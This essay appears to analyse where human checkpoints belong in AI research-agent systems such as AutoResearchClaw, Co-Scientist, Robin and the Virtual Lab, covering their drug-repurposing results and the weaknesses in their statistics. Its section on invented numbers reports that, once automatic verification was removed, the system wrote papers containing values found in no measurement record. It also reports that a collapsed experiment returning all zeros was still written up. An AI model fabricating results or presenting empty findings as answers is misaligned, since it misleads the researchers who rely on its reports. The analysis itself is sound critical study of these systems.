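Scripts have the advantage that every schedule covering a given stage received the same material there, so in principle no schedule could do better because its reviewer was more alert or knew more. On a topic about combining several models into one, for example, the early guidance cut an experiment from 240 combinations of settings to a feasible 60 and prescribed suitable statistical tests. Ten live reviewers would each have answered differently, and separating the reviewer's effect from the schedule's would have taken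 many more runs.

Liu and colleagues audited twenty papers from the Full-Auto and Step-by-Step runs for formatting defects. All twenty had the abstract in the wrong place, and sixteen included the same figure twice. One Step-by-Step paper cited only two sources. A person who opened these papers would have seen such faults at once, but the script that supposedly approved the Step-by-Step papers at every stage could not detect them.

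The scripts may also understate what live supervision can do. Of the 13 invalid runs, 11 stopped at the draft stage because they had no usable measurements. The causes included missing software packages, datasets that wouldn't load and experiments too large for the time available. A researcher at her own computer could often install a missing package and carry on, whereas guidance written beforehand helps only if its author foresaw the problem.

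### Who scored the papers

Liu and colleagues label the quality figures for the one topic they describe in detail as "Stage-20" scores, which means the system's own quality gate produced them. They don't state who or what scored the papers on the other topics, but it was probably the same gate.

If so, the scores are not independent of the guidance. CoPilot, Gate-Only, Post-Experiment and Step-by-Step all supplied input at the quality gate. Unless that gate sends the paper back, only archiving, export and citation checks follow, so guidance at this stage can do little to improve the science, though it may well change the score.

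The results fit this suspicion. Assuming Thorough stops at the end of each phase, the four schedules that covered the quality gate have mean scores from 5.03 to 7.27, and the other three have means from 4.03 to 4.86. The two closest schedules, Gate-Only and Pre-Experiment, both stop at literature screening and experiment design, but Gate-Only's third stop is at the quality gate and Pre-Experiment's is at the hypotheses. Gate-Only scored 0.75 points higher. With so few schedules and such small gaps, this could be a coincidence, and only a grader who never sees the guidance could settle the question.

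Liu and colleagues did use separate graders in another test, where two software agents scored the code, its execution and the analysis of results on 25 topics, using a detailed rubric. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596, an improvement of about 9%. In the ten-topic comparison, CoPilot's mean quality was 80% higher than Full-Auto's. The two gains need not match, because the rubric doesn't assess the whole paper, but the 9% gain is the better guide to how much the guidance improved the research.

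### Early guidance and late guidance

Liu and colleagues argue that early and late guidance fix different faults. Early guidance makes the experiment feasible, as when it cut the 240 combinations to 60. Late guidance limits the paper's claims to what the measurements support, but it can't supply missing measurements. This account of how research goes wrong is sensible and explains why a schedule might need both kinds of guidance.

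The figures only partly support this claim. Pre-Experiment produced eight valid runs, the same as Full-Auto, so the count doesn't show the claimed effect on feasibility. Its mean quality was only 0.25 points higher. Post-Experiment raised mean quality by about one point among the papers it completed, but four of its ten runs were invalid.

Post-Experiment and Full-Auto are the same until the analysis of results, which comes after the first round of experiments. They should therefore fail to produce data about equally often, yet one had four invalid runs and the other had two. If two nearly identical procedures can differ by two topics by chance, then CoPilot's two failures against none for Gate-Only and Step-by-Step are weak evidence of which schedule is more reliable.

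The best evidence for combining early and late guidance is that CoPilot had seven papers accepted, while each of its halves had three. Its gain in mean quality was also much larger than the two halves' gains combined. This would make sense if a good paper needs both a working experiment and honest claims, since fixing only one would leave the paper flawed. But Gate-Only also has stops before and after the experiment and scored only 5.03, so having stops at both points isn't enough to reproduce CoPilot's result.

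### Eight methods and eight zeros

Topic T10 was which version of cross-validation works best when data are scarce. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will perform on new data. The researcher holds back part of the data, trains the model on the rest, tests it on the part held back, and repeats this with different parts. In the leave-one-out version, each part is a single example, which can take many more rounds of training.

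*ARC Bench*, the published set of benchmark tasks, uses estimation bias as the main measure for this topic, and lower is better. The Full-Auto run planned eight cross-validation methods, and the reported bias for all eight was exactly zero, with no variance. These zeros came from a collapsed experiment rather than perfect methods, so the results gave no reason to prefer one method over another.

The system still wrote a paper. Its numeric check compares the numbers in a draft with a registry of values the experiment produced, and these zeros were in the registry because the code had measured them. The check could establish that nobody had invented the numbers, but not that the experiment had answered the question. The paper scored 4.0.

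In the CoPilot run, the system received guidance to verify that the methods gave different results, keep leave-one-out within the time budget, and claim only what the logs contained. The new experiment compared nine procedures and found differences among them. The resulting paper, which was exploratory and stated its limitations, scored 8.0. Liu and colleagues credit the guidance on the experiment's design and note that late advice about writing could not have recovered the missing evidence.

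The guidance fits the failure suspiciously well, and the paper doesn't report whether the person who wrote the guidance had already seen the zeros. If so, the script contained hindsight that no reviewer at the design stage would have had. The debating agents in the CoPilot run also questioned whether the design could detect differences, so the guidance may not deserve all the credit. With only one run under each schedule, we can't tell how often either outcome would recur.

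In the Full-Auto run, an automatic checker flagged the identical results and zero variance, but the run continued. If a rule had halted the project until someone looked at the warning, a person would have seen the fault, without uncertainty estimates or clever guidance written in advance. This seems to me the most practical lesson of the case, though no one has tested such a rule.

### Why approving every stage scored lower

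Step-by-Step includes all six of CoPilot's stops and should have received the same guidance at each, yet its papers scored about two points lower. Most of Step-by-Step's other 17 stops were plain approvals. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to these approvals, which they claim "add noise without information".

They do not test this explanation, and it is unclear how it would work. In AutoResearchClaw's guide, approving a stage only accepts the output and lets the next stage begin. If the scripted approvals did the same, they gave the model nothing new that could confuse it. A direct test would add empty approvals to the CoPilot schedule, repeat each run several times and record the exact text the model received.

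CoPilot may instead have received more advice. The results table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. If the text is right, CoPilot had 13 interventions beyond its six fixed stops, perhaps from SmartPause, and some may have included guidance that Step-by-Step never got. The contrast between a few targeted interventions and exhaustive oversight would then be much weaker than the table suggests.

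*MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials science, logs human interventions by role, such as supplying missing knowledge, changing the goal, ruling out a method or stopping the run. A similar log for CoPilot would show what its extra interventions contained, which a count alone can't show.

Variation between runs probably also explains some of the gap. In a separate experiment on the same ten topics, Liu and colleagues ran the unattended system three times per topic and kept the best result. Mean quality was 5.62, compared with 4.03 for the single Full-Auto runs. They caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, but if retries alone can add about 1.6 points, individual runs probably vary a great deal. Averaging over topics removes part of that variation, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between CoPilot and Step-by-Step.

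### Invented numbers and higher acceptance

In the experiment with three attempts per topic, Liu and colleagues also tested the system without automatic verification. Three of the ten selected papers reached the acceptance mark with the full system, and five did when they removed the registry of measured values. They inspected the papers by hand and found that three of those five contained values absent from any measurement record.

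Removing the check increased the number of accepted papers but left only two without invented values. Mean quality fell slightly, from 5.62 to 5.48. Keeping the best of three attempts may have made the problem worse, because an invented result can look better than a real one and be selected for that reason.

People found these fabrications by comparing the papers with the experimental records, a tedious task that software can do for every number. It makes sense to run that comparison before a paper reaches a person, and leave the person to judge whether the measurements answer the question. The check on the cross-validation topic failed at that judgment.

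### Placement with live researchers

No published study appears to have tested different numbers or positions of checkpoints with live researchers while keeping the system and topics the same. Schmidgall and colleagues studied live users, but every user reviewed every subtask.

*PaperClaw* reports a small comparison between an autonomous run and one in which a person gave feedback throughout. The same automated judge gave both resulting papers a 7.0. It gave a 3.0 to a draft from another autonomous run, which stalled before producing any measurements, and *PaperClaw* concludes that human steering mainly helps the weakest runs. That may be true, but the autonomous and steered runs covered different topics, so their equal scores don't show what steering changed.

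Experience from everyday use suggests an early approval checkpoint followed by lighter review. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (*The Agentic Researcher*, 2026) describe a workflow for mathematics and machine learning in which the agent asks clarifying questions and writes a plan, which the researcher approves or refines before work begins. The researcher then reads the agent's report from time to time and changes its priorities while it continues to run. Their longest session without intervention lasted more than 20 hours. They warn that an agent can pursue an unproductive direction for too long, especially if the plan lacks detail, which is a good reason to spend time on the first approval. They offer the workflow as practical guidance and do not compare it with other checkpoint schedules.

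Live interventions can also be much more mundane than those in the scripts. The *MatHarness* case study includes choosing which hardware should run calculations of different sizes, limiting which processes the agent could kill on shared machines, and fixing a loop in which a job kept failing when it resumed. These problems resemble the missing packages and unloadable datasets in AutoResearchClaw's failed runs. If the schedule only has checkpoints for hypotheses, designs and drafts, the researcher could be waiting to make a scientific decision while the run has stopped over a problem she could fix in a few minutes.

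## Choosing which hypotheses go forward

One of the six stops in AutoResearchClaw's CoPilot schedule comes at the hypothesis stage, when the reviewer has only a written argument to judge. Google's Co-Scientist produces and ranks hypotheses for scientists to test, so most of its human review happens at this stage. Google and its academic partners released a preprint about Co-Scientist in February 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in May 2026.

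### How Co-Scientist produces a ranked list

A scientist starts a run by writing a goal in ordinary language, along with any preferences and experimental constraints. In the leukaemia study, the goal was to find an existing drug that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, and concentrations of it that a laboratory could test. The goal also included inhibiting the growth of MOLM-13, a line of leukaemia cells.

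In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) divide the work among specialised agents, all using the Gemini 2.0 language model. The Generation agent comes up with hypotheses by searching the literature and simulating debates. The Reflection agent checks them against web sources and works through how the proposed mechanism would play out. The Ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs. The Evolution agent then improves hypotheses by simplifying them, extending them or borrowing from other ideas, and a Proximity agent measures how similar they are to one another. The other agents receive a summary of what tended to win and lose in the tournament, which they can use in the next round. Finally, the Meta-review agent turns the top-ranked hypotheses into an overview for the scientist.

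The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the expected result of a game between them. Here the players are hypotheses, and the Ranking agent picks the winner of each match, in some cases after a simulated debate. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

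and after the match A's new rating is

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K controls how far one result can move a rating.

A new hypothesis starts at 1200. Against one rated 1300, its expected score is 0.36, so it should win about 36% of such matches. If K is 32, a common value in chess used here only as an illustration, a win raises its rating by 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and lowers its opponent's by the same amount. A loss would lower its rating by only about 12 points, because a loss was the more likely result.

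An Elo rating therefore measures how often a hypothesis beats its rivals when a language model is the judge. It doesn't estimate the chance that a drug will work, and a tournament among thirty useless drugs would still have a winner. Since the agents learn which arguments win, later hypotheses might win more often without being more likely to hold up in an experiment. Gottweis and colleagues call Elo a limited metric and want more objective ones that better reflect what expert scientists prefer.

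While Co-Scientist's agents work, the scientist can steer them by adding her own hypotheses to the tournament, reviewing the system's hypotheses, or redirecting the search by chat. Approval comes after the run, when she decides which hypotheses to test in the laboratory. That decision is a checkpoint in the wider research project rather than in Co-Scientist's run.

The system rejects hypotheses that lose in the tournament and those that an automated safety review flags as potentially unsafe. It does not show the flagged hypotheses to the scientist.

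### From thirty leukaemia drugs to five

Gottweis and colleagues first had the system search for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs across 33 types of cancer, or 75,900 possible drug-cancer pairs. They kept a pair for expert review only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 in the system's own review and at least 0.99 on a measure from the Cancer Dependency Map, which estimates the probability that a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to survive. They describe the measure as a sanity check that is unlikely to predict whether a drug works. A cut-off of 0.99 is very strict for a sanity check and may have removed useful drugs along with the obvious mistakes.

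Oncologists then rated the surviving ideas, which the system had rewritten in the format of a one-page summary for a US grant application. Before the rating, one oncologist screened the summaries and removed any that were clinically implausible or had little chance of reaching patients. Pamidronate was among the rejected drugs. In observational studies, patients whose cancer had spread to their bones had done better on it, but the oncologist attributed this to fewer fractures and other bone complications, not to any effect on the tumour. An expert can catch this kind of error at this stage, where the data are real and only the interpretation is wrong. The screening also removed hypotheses outside the available reviewers' specialties, regardless of their merit.

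Six oncologists from one institution rated the 78 proposals on 15 criteria, and their ratings were consistently favourable. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may partly explain these ratings. The criteria also included clear writing and well-defined endpoints, which a language model can supply whether or not the drug works.

For the first laboratory test on leukaemia, oncologists received the thirty top-ranked candidates. They favoured drugs that act on several processes, especially inflammation, metabolism and abnormal cell growth, because these processes contribute to relapse and resistance to treatment. They also considered what earlier research suggested about each drug's effect on leukaemia cells. They chose five drugs, three of which (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the viability of MOLM-13 cells.

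Such tests usually measure potency by IC50, the concentration at which a drug halves the measured activity, so a lower IC50 means a more potent drug. Binimetinib's IC50 was as low as 7 nanomolar (nM, billionths of a mole per litre). The two drugs that failed were pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate. The experts had chosen the statins pravastatin and cerivastatin for the same expected effects on metabolism and on transport inside fast-growing cells. Only cerivastatin worked, which could not have been predicted from that reasoning alone.

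All five drugs had some existing evidence behind them. In a second test, Gottweis and colleagues wanted to show that the system could propose entirely new uses "without oversight", so they had it rank candidates without the Dependency Map scores or expert feedback. Experts still decided what to test, taking the three highest-ranked drugs that had no earlier laboratory or clinical data in AML. One of the three, KIRA6, worked, with an IC50 of 13 nM in the KG-1 cell line, 517 nM in MOLM-13 and 817 nM in HL-60. It was about forty times less potent against MOLM-13, the cell line named in the goal, than against KG-1.

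In the first test, the experts picked the drugs they thought most promising, so its three successes depend on their judgement as well as the system's output. In the second, they applied a rule about novelty and otherwise followed the ranking. The second test, in which one of three drugs succeeded, is therefore the better guide to what the system can do alone, though the sample is small.

These results also come only from cells. Nature Asia's press release on the published paper, titled *Artificial intelligence* (2026), repeats the researchers' warning that the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. A drug that kills cells in a dish may never reach a tumour at the same concentration, or may harm healthy tissue when it does.

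### Three targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can end in liver failure. The goal of this study was to find epigenetic changes that contribute to scarring, meaning changes that affect how active genes are without altering the DNA sequence. Experts selected three of the fifteen top-ranked hypotheses, and the laboratory tested drugs aimed at the three targets in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown for experiments. Drugs against two of the targets reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. Gottweis and colleagues report that one of the effective drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators had already approved for a cancer.

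*AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory work in more detail. The preprint covers 14 drugs, and the journal version covers 25. Of those 25, five had significant anti-fibrotic activity, two from Co-Scientist and three that earlier research had already identified. A scar-promoting protein caused changes in chromatin, the packaging of DNA, and vorinostat reduced those changes by 91%. That is a large effect on one part of the process, but it does not mean 91% less scarring.

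The larger set of drugs gives a rough base rate, which the leukaemia study lacks. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked, and if those three were among the 25, so did three of the other 22. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But the researchers didn't choose the other 22 at random, so this is only a hint that the shortlist was better than an ordinary one.

The study also compared Co-Scientist's choices with an expert's. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz asked Co-Scientist for three candidate drugs and chose two himself because they featured prominently in the fibrosis literature. His two showed no benefit. The comparison was set up fairly, but if two of five drugs work, there is a 30% chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three even if the drugs were assigned at random. Prominence in the literature is also a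 crude way to choose, and an expert who studied each drug's mechanism might do better.

Google DeepMind's account begins with three candidates, whereas the preprint describes experts selecting three from fifteen hypotheses. The two may describe different steps, but a reader who sees only Google DeepMind's account will probably credit Co-Scientist with a choice that people helped to make.

| Study | On the list | Who chose, and how | Tested | Worked | Reported effect |
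|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, drugs with existing evidence | 30 drugs | Oncologists, by mechanism and relevance to AML | 5 | 3 | IC50 as low as 7 nM (binimetinib) |
| Leukaemia, new uses | A ranked list | Experts, taking the top three without earlier AML data | 3 | 1 | IC50 of 13, 517 and 817 nM in three cell lines (KIRA6) |
| Liver fibrosis | 15 hypotheses | Experts, from the top-ranked hypotheses | 3 targets | 2 | Chromatin changes reduced by 91% (vorinostat) |

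### The candidates left untested

Gottweis and colleagues report no tests of the 25 leukaemia drugs that the oncologists passed over, or of the 12 remaining liver hypotheses. We therefore know how often the experts approved something that failed, but not how often they rejected something that would have worked.

The first leukaemia test illustrates the size of this gap. Let w be the number of the 25 rejected drugs that would have worked. The experts then found 3 of the 3 + w effective drugs on the list. If w is zero, they found every one. If w is 15, the rejected drugs had the same 60% success rate as the chosen ones, and the experts did no better than choosing five drugs at random. If all 25 would have worked, the experts found only 11% of the effective drugs. The experiment rules out none of these cases, though the last is very unlikely.

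Even the 60% success rate is uncertain. With three successes out of five, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%.

A reviewer also learns more from wrongly approving a hypothesis than from wrongly rejecting one. An oncologist who approves dimethyl fumarate for testing finds out within the study that it failed and can adjust her views. If she wrongly rejects a drug, it goes untested, and she may reject similar drugs for years without her record showing the mistake. A log of her reasons, like the one Paper Pilot keeps, would let a later researcher identify which rejections to revisit, but only testing the drugs could show which rejections were wrong.

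### Ratings before and after the work

To measure both errors, researchers have to carry out ideas without first choosing the ones they like. Si and colleagues came close to this in a study of AI research, where carrying out an idea means writing code and running experiments.

In 2024, a large blind study compared research ideas from human experts with ideas from a language model. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model looked up related papers and generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic. The system then removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss-system tournament, in which each round pairs competitors with similar records. Reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that early studies of this kind found that model ideas seem highly novel but are often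 less feasible or less well grounded than human ones.

Nobody had carried out the ideas at that point. Si and colleagues noted that judging an idea without executing it is subjective even for experts, and that its apparent novelty might not hold up once someone carried it out. The headline result was nonetheless easy to read as evidence that models had better ideas than researchers.

They tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) by randomly assigning each of 43 expert researchers an idea from either an expert or a model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Si and colleagues then compared each idea's scores before and after the project. The table gives the average changes reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, on scales of 1 to 10, and adds the difference between the two groups.

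| Criterion | Change for model ideas | Change for human ideas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 | 1.83 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 | 1.35 |

After execution, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four criteria. Reviewers of the written ideas had rated the model's higher on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83, but after execution the model's ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78. This difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one observation, so the study does not establish that the human ideas were better. It does show that much of the model's apparent lead came from judging proposals before anyone had results.

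Si and colleagues checked whether the people carrying out the projects had changed the model ideas for the worse, and ruled this out as the explanation. They point instead to the information reviewers had. Reviewers of a finished project could see its results and hold it to a stricter standard, whereas reviewers of a proposal often had to guess how the experiment would turn out.

The way the model's ideas reached the reviewers may also have contributed, although this is an inference that the study did not test. If an idea's score is its real quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of an idea's lead over the rest is error. When a system generates thousands of ideas and keeps the highest scorers, those ideas have large leads and therefore, on average, large errors in their favour. Human reviewers will make some of the same errors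 if they are impressed by the same features that the automatic ranker scores highly. Co-Scientist also generates many hypotheses and ranks them by their written arguments, so its shortlists could have this problem too.

The figures may not apply directly to Co-Scientist. Forty-three projects is a small sample, although they took thousands of hours of work. The projects were in computing, where a failed idea may produce a dull result that someone can still write up, while a leukaemia drug either reduces cell viability or doesn't. The ideas also came from a 2024 model, and a newer one might propose fewer that sound good but fail.

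These figures are averages over groups, which is a more important limitation for checkpoints. The human ideas' average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly changed after execution, but reviewers could still have misjudged individual ideas, because half could have gained two points while the other half lost two. A person at a checkpoint needs to know which ideas will succeed, so the relevant figure is the correlation across ideas between ratings before and after execution.

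### Choosing is cheaper than testing everything

Somebody still has to choose, because there are too many hypotheses to test them all. At 100 hours a project, carrying out all 4,000 rough ideas on one of the topics in the 2024 study would take one person about 200 years of full-time work. Nobody could properly test all 75,900 of Co-Scientist's drug-cancer pairs either. Even a reviewer who is only slightly better than chance can save a laboratory months of work by spending an afternoon on the choice.

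This is right, but it supports selecting drugs, not necessarily having experts select them. A laboratory that can test only five of the thirty drugs could also take the system's top five or pick five at random. Showing that the oncologists improved the selection would require comparing their five with those alternatives. The argument is also weaker for short lists. Guan and colleagues' laboratory eventually assessed 25 drugs in liver organoids, so testing thirty in a standard cell assay seems feasible.

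Experts have one clear advantage over the system. Co-Scientist reads the open published literature, which contains few failed experiments because researchers seldom publish them. Gottweis and colleagues point out that an experienced scientist may know about such failures and use them to set priorities. For example, someone who remembers a colleague testing a compound without success can save the laboratory from repeating the experiment. This seems to me the best argument for a human checkpoint at this stage, and it suggests asking reviewers for specific knowledge that the system lacks, as well as for an overall impression of each idea.

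It is less clear that a language model could take over the choice. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites evidence that model judges vary considerably from task to task and need checking against human ratings, and that model-written reviews concentrate on technical validity and address novelty less than expert reviews do. Si and colleagues propose, as future work, training a model to predict the results of executed experiments, which would at least be the right thing to predict. Any such model would need examples of failed ideas as well as successful ones. If its training data came only from projects that experts had approved, it would learn little about the ideas they had wrongly rejected.

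A laboratory could begin to measure its false rejections by testing a few discarded candidates chosen at random. If the leukaemia team had tested five of the 25 rejected drugs and all five had failed, a 95% confidence limit would still allow ten of the 25 to be effective. Five extra tests could therefore reveal poor screening if several of the drugs worked, but more tests would be needed to show that the screening was good. Pooling such tests over many projects would give firmer figures, especially if the reviewers had written down beforehand how likely they thought each candidate was to succeed.

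Another possibility is to run a small pilot on more of the ideas before asking for approval. Si and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers judge an idea quite differently once they see how an experiment turned out, and for a computing project a rough first experiment may take far less than the full 100 hours. The expert could then judge some data as well as an argument, although a weak pilot could lead them to reject a good idea that needed more work.

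## Approving and performing laboratory experiments

Testing a hypothesis about cells or proteins takes a laboratory, and neither Co-Scientist nor Robin can run one. People must approve the spending, order the materials, turn the proposal into steps a laboratory can follow, carry them out, and return the data to the system. They can refuse or change the plan at any of these points. Physical experiments therefore create a human checkpoint even in systems designed without one.

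These unplanned checkpoints tend to leave worse records than the gates in Paper Pilot or the economics system, because nobody has to choose a verdict from a list or justify the choice. If a scientist drops a test because a supplier has run out of a reagent, the published paper may describe only the test she ran instead.

The experiment is also a check, and it can reveal problems that the person who approved it missed. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes agents that design aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that stick to a chosen protein. Laboratory results came back every one to two weeks, at $1 to $3 per candidate. When the target was the muscle protein myoglobin, the agents found a type of folded strand that bound strongly, and they used it heavily. A reviewer would have had good reasons to approve these strands on paper. Later data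 showed that they also stuck to other proteins, and specificity for myoglobin fell from 75.0% to 19.1%. The agents identified the problem, changed their strategy and brought specificity back to 72.4%.

Demand for this kind of check is growing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

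### Robin's two rounds of drug tests

Ghareeb and Chang applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The disease involves the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells at the back of the eye. RPE cells swallow and digest the worn-out tips that the eye's light-sensing cells shed, a process called phagocytosis, but they do this poorly in patients with the disease.

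Robin started with only the name of the disease. It used a literature agent called Crow to review 151 papers, then proposed ten disease mechanisms with a cell test for each. A language model compared the proposals in pairs, and the top-ranked one tested whether a drug makes RPE cells engulf more material. Robin then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs. A second literature agent, Falcon, wrote a report on each drug, and a language-model judge ranked the drugs by comparing 300 of the 435 possible pairs.

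In the first round of tests, Y-27632, a drug that blocks the enzyme Rho kinase (ROCK), increased phagocytosis. Robin suggested sequencing the RNA of treated cells to find out which genes had become more or less active, and the laboratory did so. The main finding was a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. Ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan has approved for glaucoma, did best.

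People made decisions throughout this process.

| Step | What people decided | Reason given | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Experts compared candidates, and a model turned their choices into the judge's instructions | To match expert preferences | Which drugs ranked highest |
| First drug list | To test the top candidates | Their rank | Which drugs had a chance to work |
| Test material | To use glowing bacterial particles instead of the eye-cell fragments Robin suggested | Availability | What the test measures |
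| Doses | To use the highest suitable concentration found in the literature | None | How drugs compare with one another |
| Data analysis | To give the analysis agent instructions written by experts | Reliable results | Size and significance of the effects |
| RNA sequencing | To run Robin's follow-up, with a person preparing the sequence data | To study how the drug works | Which genes appear important |
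| Second drug list | To test ten of the new candidates | None | Which drug could come out on top |

When the experts who shaped the ranking saw the same pair of candidates again, they made the same choice 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The language-model judge did so 88% of the time. A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer report. But if experts reverse nearly four choices in ten, a single expert's approval of one candidate over another carries little information. The judge's top ten also included an average of 7.25 of the experts' top ten, though some of that agreement is unsurprising because the judge's instructions drew on the experts' own comparisons.

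It is unclear how many drugs the researchers tested in the first round. Ghareeb and Chang list five candidates, one of which combined two compounds, AICAR and TUDCA. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's announcement of the work (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as ten. The preprint's dose list supports ten. It contains 21 compounds, which matches ten first-round candidates (including the pair) and ten second-round candidates. Five first-round candidates would leave five compounds unexplained. If ten is right, the preprint's account of the first round omits half the candidates tested, and a reader can't work out the success rate.

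Ghareeb and Chang also do not explain whether the model or a person paired AICAR with TUDCA. Robin's published instructions required the model to propose single drugs, not combinations, so if the model proposed the pair, it did not follow them.

### Changing the particles and setting the doses

Robin had suggested feeding the RPE cells labelled outer segments, the fragments of light-sensing cells that RPE cells swallow in the eye. The researchers instead used commercial particles made from the bacterium *E. coli*, which glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. The particles were a sensible way to measure swallowing, and using them avoided a wait for outer segments, which were harder to get. But cells can recognise bacteria and their own tissue by different routes, so a drug that speeds up the uptake of one might not speed up the uptake of the other.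 Choosing the more convenient material therefore changed what the experiment could establish about the disease.

The choice of doses may have mattered even more. The researchers looked up concentrations that others had used in cell culture and took the highest where there were several. This gave 20 micromolar for Y-27632 and 100 micromolar for ripasudil, which then outperformed Y-27632. Ghareeb and Chang take this as showing that Robin can refine its hypotheses from one round to the next, though they add that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure. That caveat deserves more weight than they give it. Both drugs block the same enzyme, and ripasudil was tested at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the result doesn't show that the second round found a better drug. The improvement credited to Robin may have come from the rule that people chose for setting doses.

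Someone should also have questioned two entries in the dose list, resveratrol at 16 millimolar and siponimod at 10 millimolar. Fingolimod, a drug closely related to siponimod, is listed at 1 micromolar, ten thousand times lower. The two millimolar figures are most likely misprints for micromolar. If they are real, the tests of those two drugs were probably worthless, because such concentrations would likely poison the cells. Either way, people handled this part of the project, and the error remained in the preprint.

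### Checking the data analysis

The laboratory measured phagocytosis with flow cytometry, which sends cells past a laser one at a time and records how brightly each glows. Before averaging the readings, an analyst has to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells by drawing boundaries on plots of the data. Doing this step, called gating, badly can create a false effect or hide a real one.

Finch, Robin's data analysis agent, did the gating by following detailed instructions. Its published prompt specifies which control sample to use when drawing the boundaries and includes a warning against excluding too many single cells. It also includes an instruction to apply a correction if the plates differ, and a recommended statistical test. Ghareeb and Chang acknowledge that Finch relies heavily on prompts from domain experts to produce reliable results. An expert who writes such a prompt is steering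 the analysis before Finch begins.

A human scientist also analysed the same data and confirmed Finch's findings for the first round. For the second, both analyses found that ripasudil increased phagocytosis, but Finch estimated a 7.5-fold increase and the scientist a 1.75-fold increase.

Ghareeb and Chang describe only one difference in method, and it can't account for this gap. The human analyst, unlike Finch, subtracted the background glow of cells that had received no particles. Subtracting the same amount from the treated and untreated readings increases their ratio, so this step should have raised the human analyst's figure, and the background was minimal anyway. The preprint reports both numbers without explaining the gap and uses Finch's in its main result.

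This is the clearest case in the Robin project of human review finding a problem, but nothing seems to have followed from it. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts "subsequently confirmed" the agent's conclusions. That is fair about the direction of the effect, but "subsequently" suggests an audit after the work rather than a checkpoint that held up the next round until somebody had resolved the disagreement. Anyone deciding whether to test ripasudil in animals needs to know which figure is right.

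Finch did better on the RNA analysis. A person sorted the sequence data and matched them to the human genome, then Finch compared gene activity. A person also did that comparison and got similar results. Finch can reach different answers from the same data, so the researchers looked for genes that most of eight runs identified. This guards against an error in one run, but not against a mistake in the prompt or the prepared data, which all eight runs share.

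### What happened to Robin's candidates

Apart from the disagreement over ripasudil, the preprint records few faults that people caught. The researchers replaced the outer segments because of supply, not because Robin's reasoning was wrong. Ghareeb and Chang report no case in which a scientist rejected a proposed assay as unsound, corrected Finch's gating, or removed a poor drug from the list, though some of this may have gone unrecorded. They also don't explain how they chose the ten drugs for the second round, so the experts could have done anything from following the ranking to picking ripasudil because they expected it to work.

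In a May 2026 update to FutureHouse's announcement, when *Nature* published the paper, Rodriques and colleagues report validation in primary human RPE stem cells, which come from human tissue. This is a useful addition to the first tests, which used the standard laboratory cell line ARPE-19, although the same team did the work. They also highlight KL001, a drug Robin proposed as a way to increase phagocytosis through the cells' daily rhythm. KL001 was already in the preprint's dose list a year earlier, but the preprint's text did not discuss it.

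Neither drug is close to being a treatment for macular degeneration. The FutureHouse team acknowledged that ripasudil needs further validation, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. Nature Asia reports that the researchers call for preclinical tests and clinical trials.

### The Virtual Lab and its agendas

*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) describes a system in which a human researcher gives a problem to an agent that plays the head of a laboratory. This agent creates specialists, such as an immunologist and a computational biologist, and a critic to find errors. The agents then discuss the project in a series of meetings.

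The human researcher writes the agenda for each meeting. According to the tutorial *The Virtual Lab*, the researcher also helps the lead agent combine the group's scripts into one workflow, then uses it to complete the project. The researchers also added software tools that the agents requested. Stanford's *Researchers create ‘virtual scientists’ to solve complex biological problems* (2025) describes a standing instruction that ruled out ideas too extravagant to test in a real laboratory. Because this rule was meant to exclude infeasible ideas in advance, a reviewer at a feasibility checkpoint may have had few left to reject.

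Most accounts of the project put human involvement at about 1%, but they don't all measure the same thing. James Zou, who led the study with John Pak, told Stanford that he or his laboratory members intervene about 1% of the time. *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job*, published by CZ Biohub, where Pak tested the designs, reports that human words made up about 1% of the conversations.

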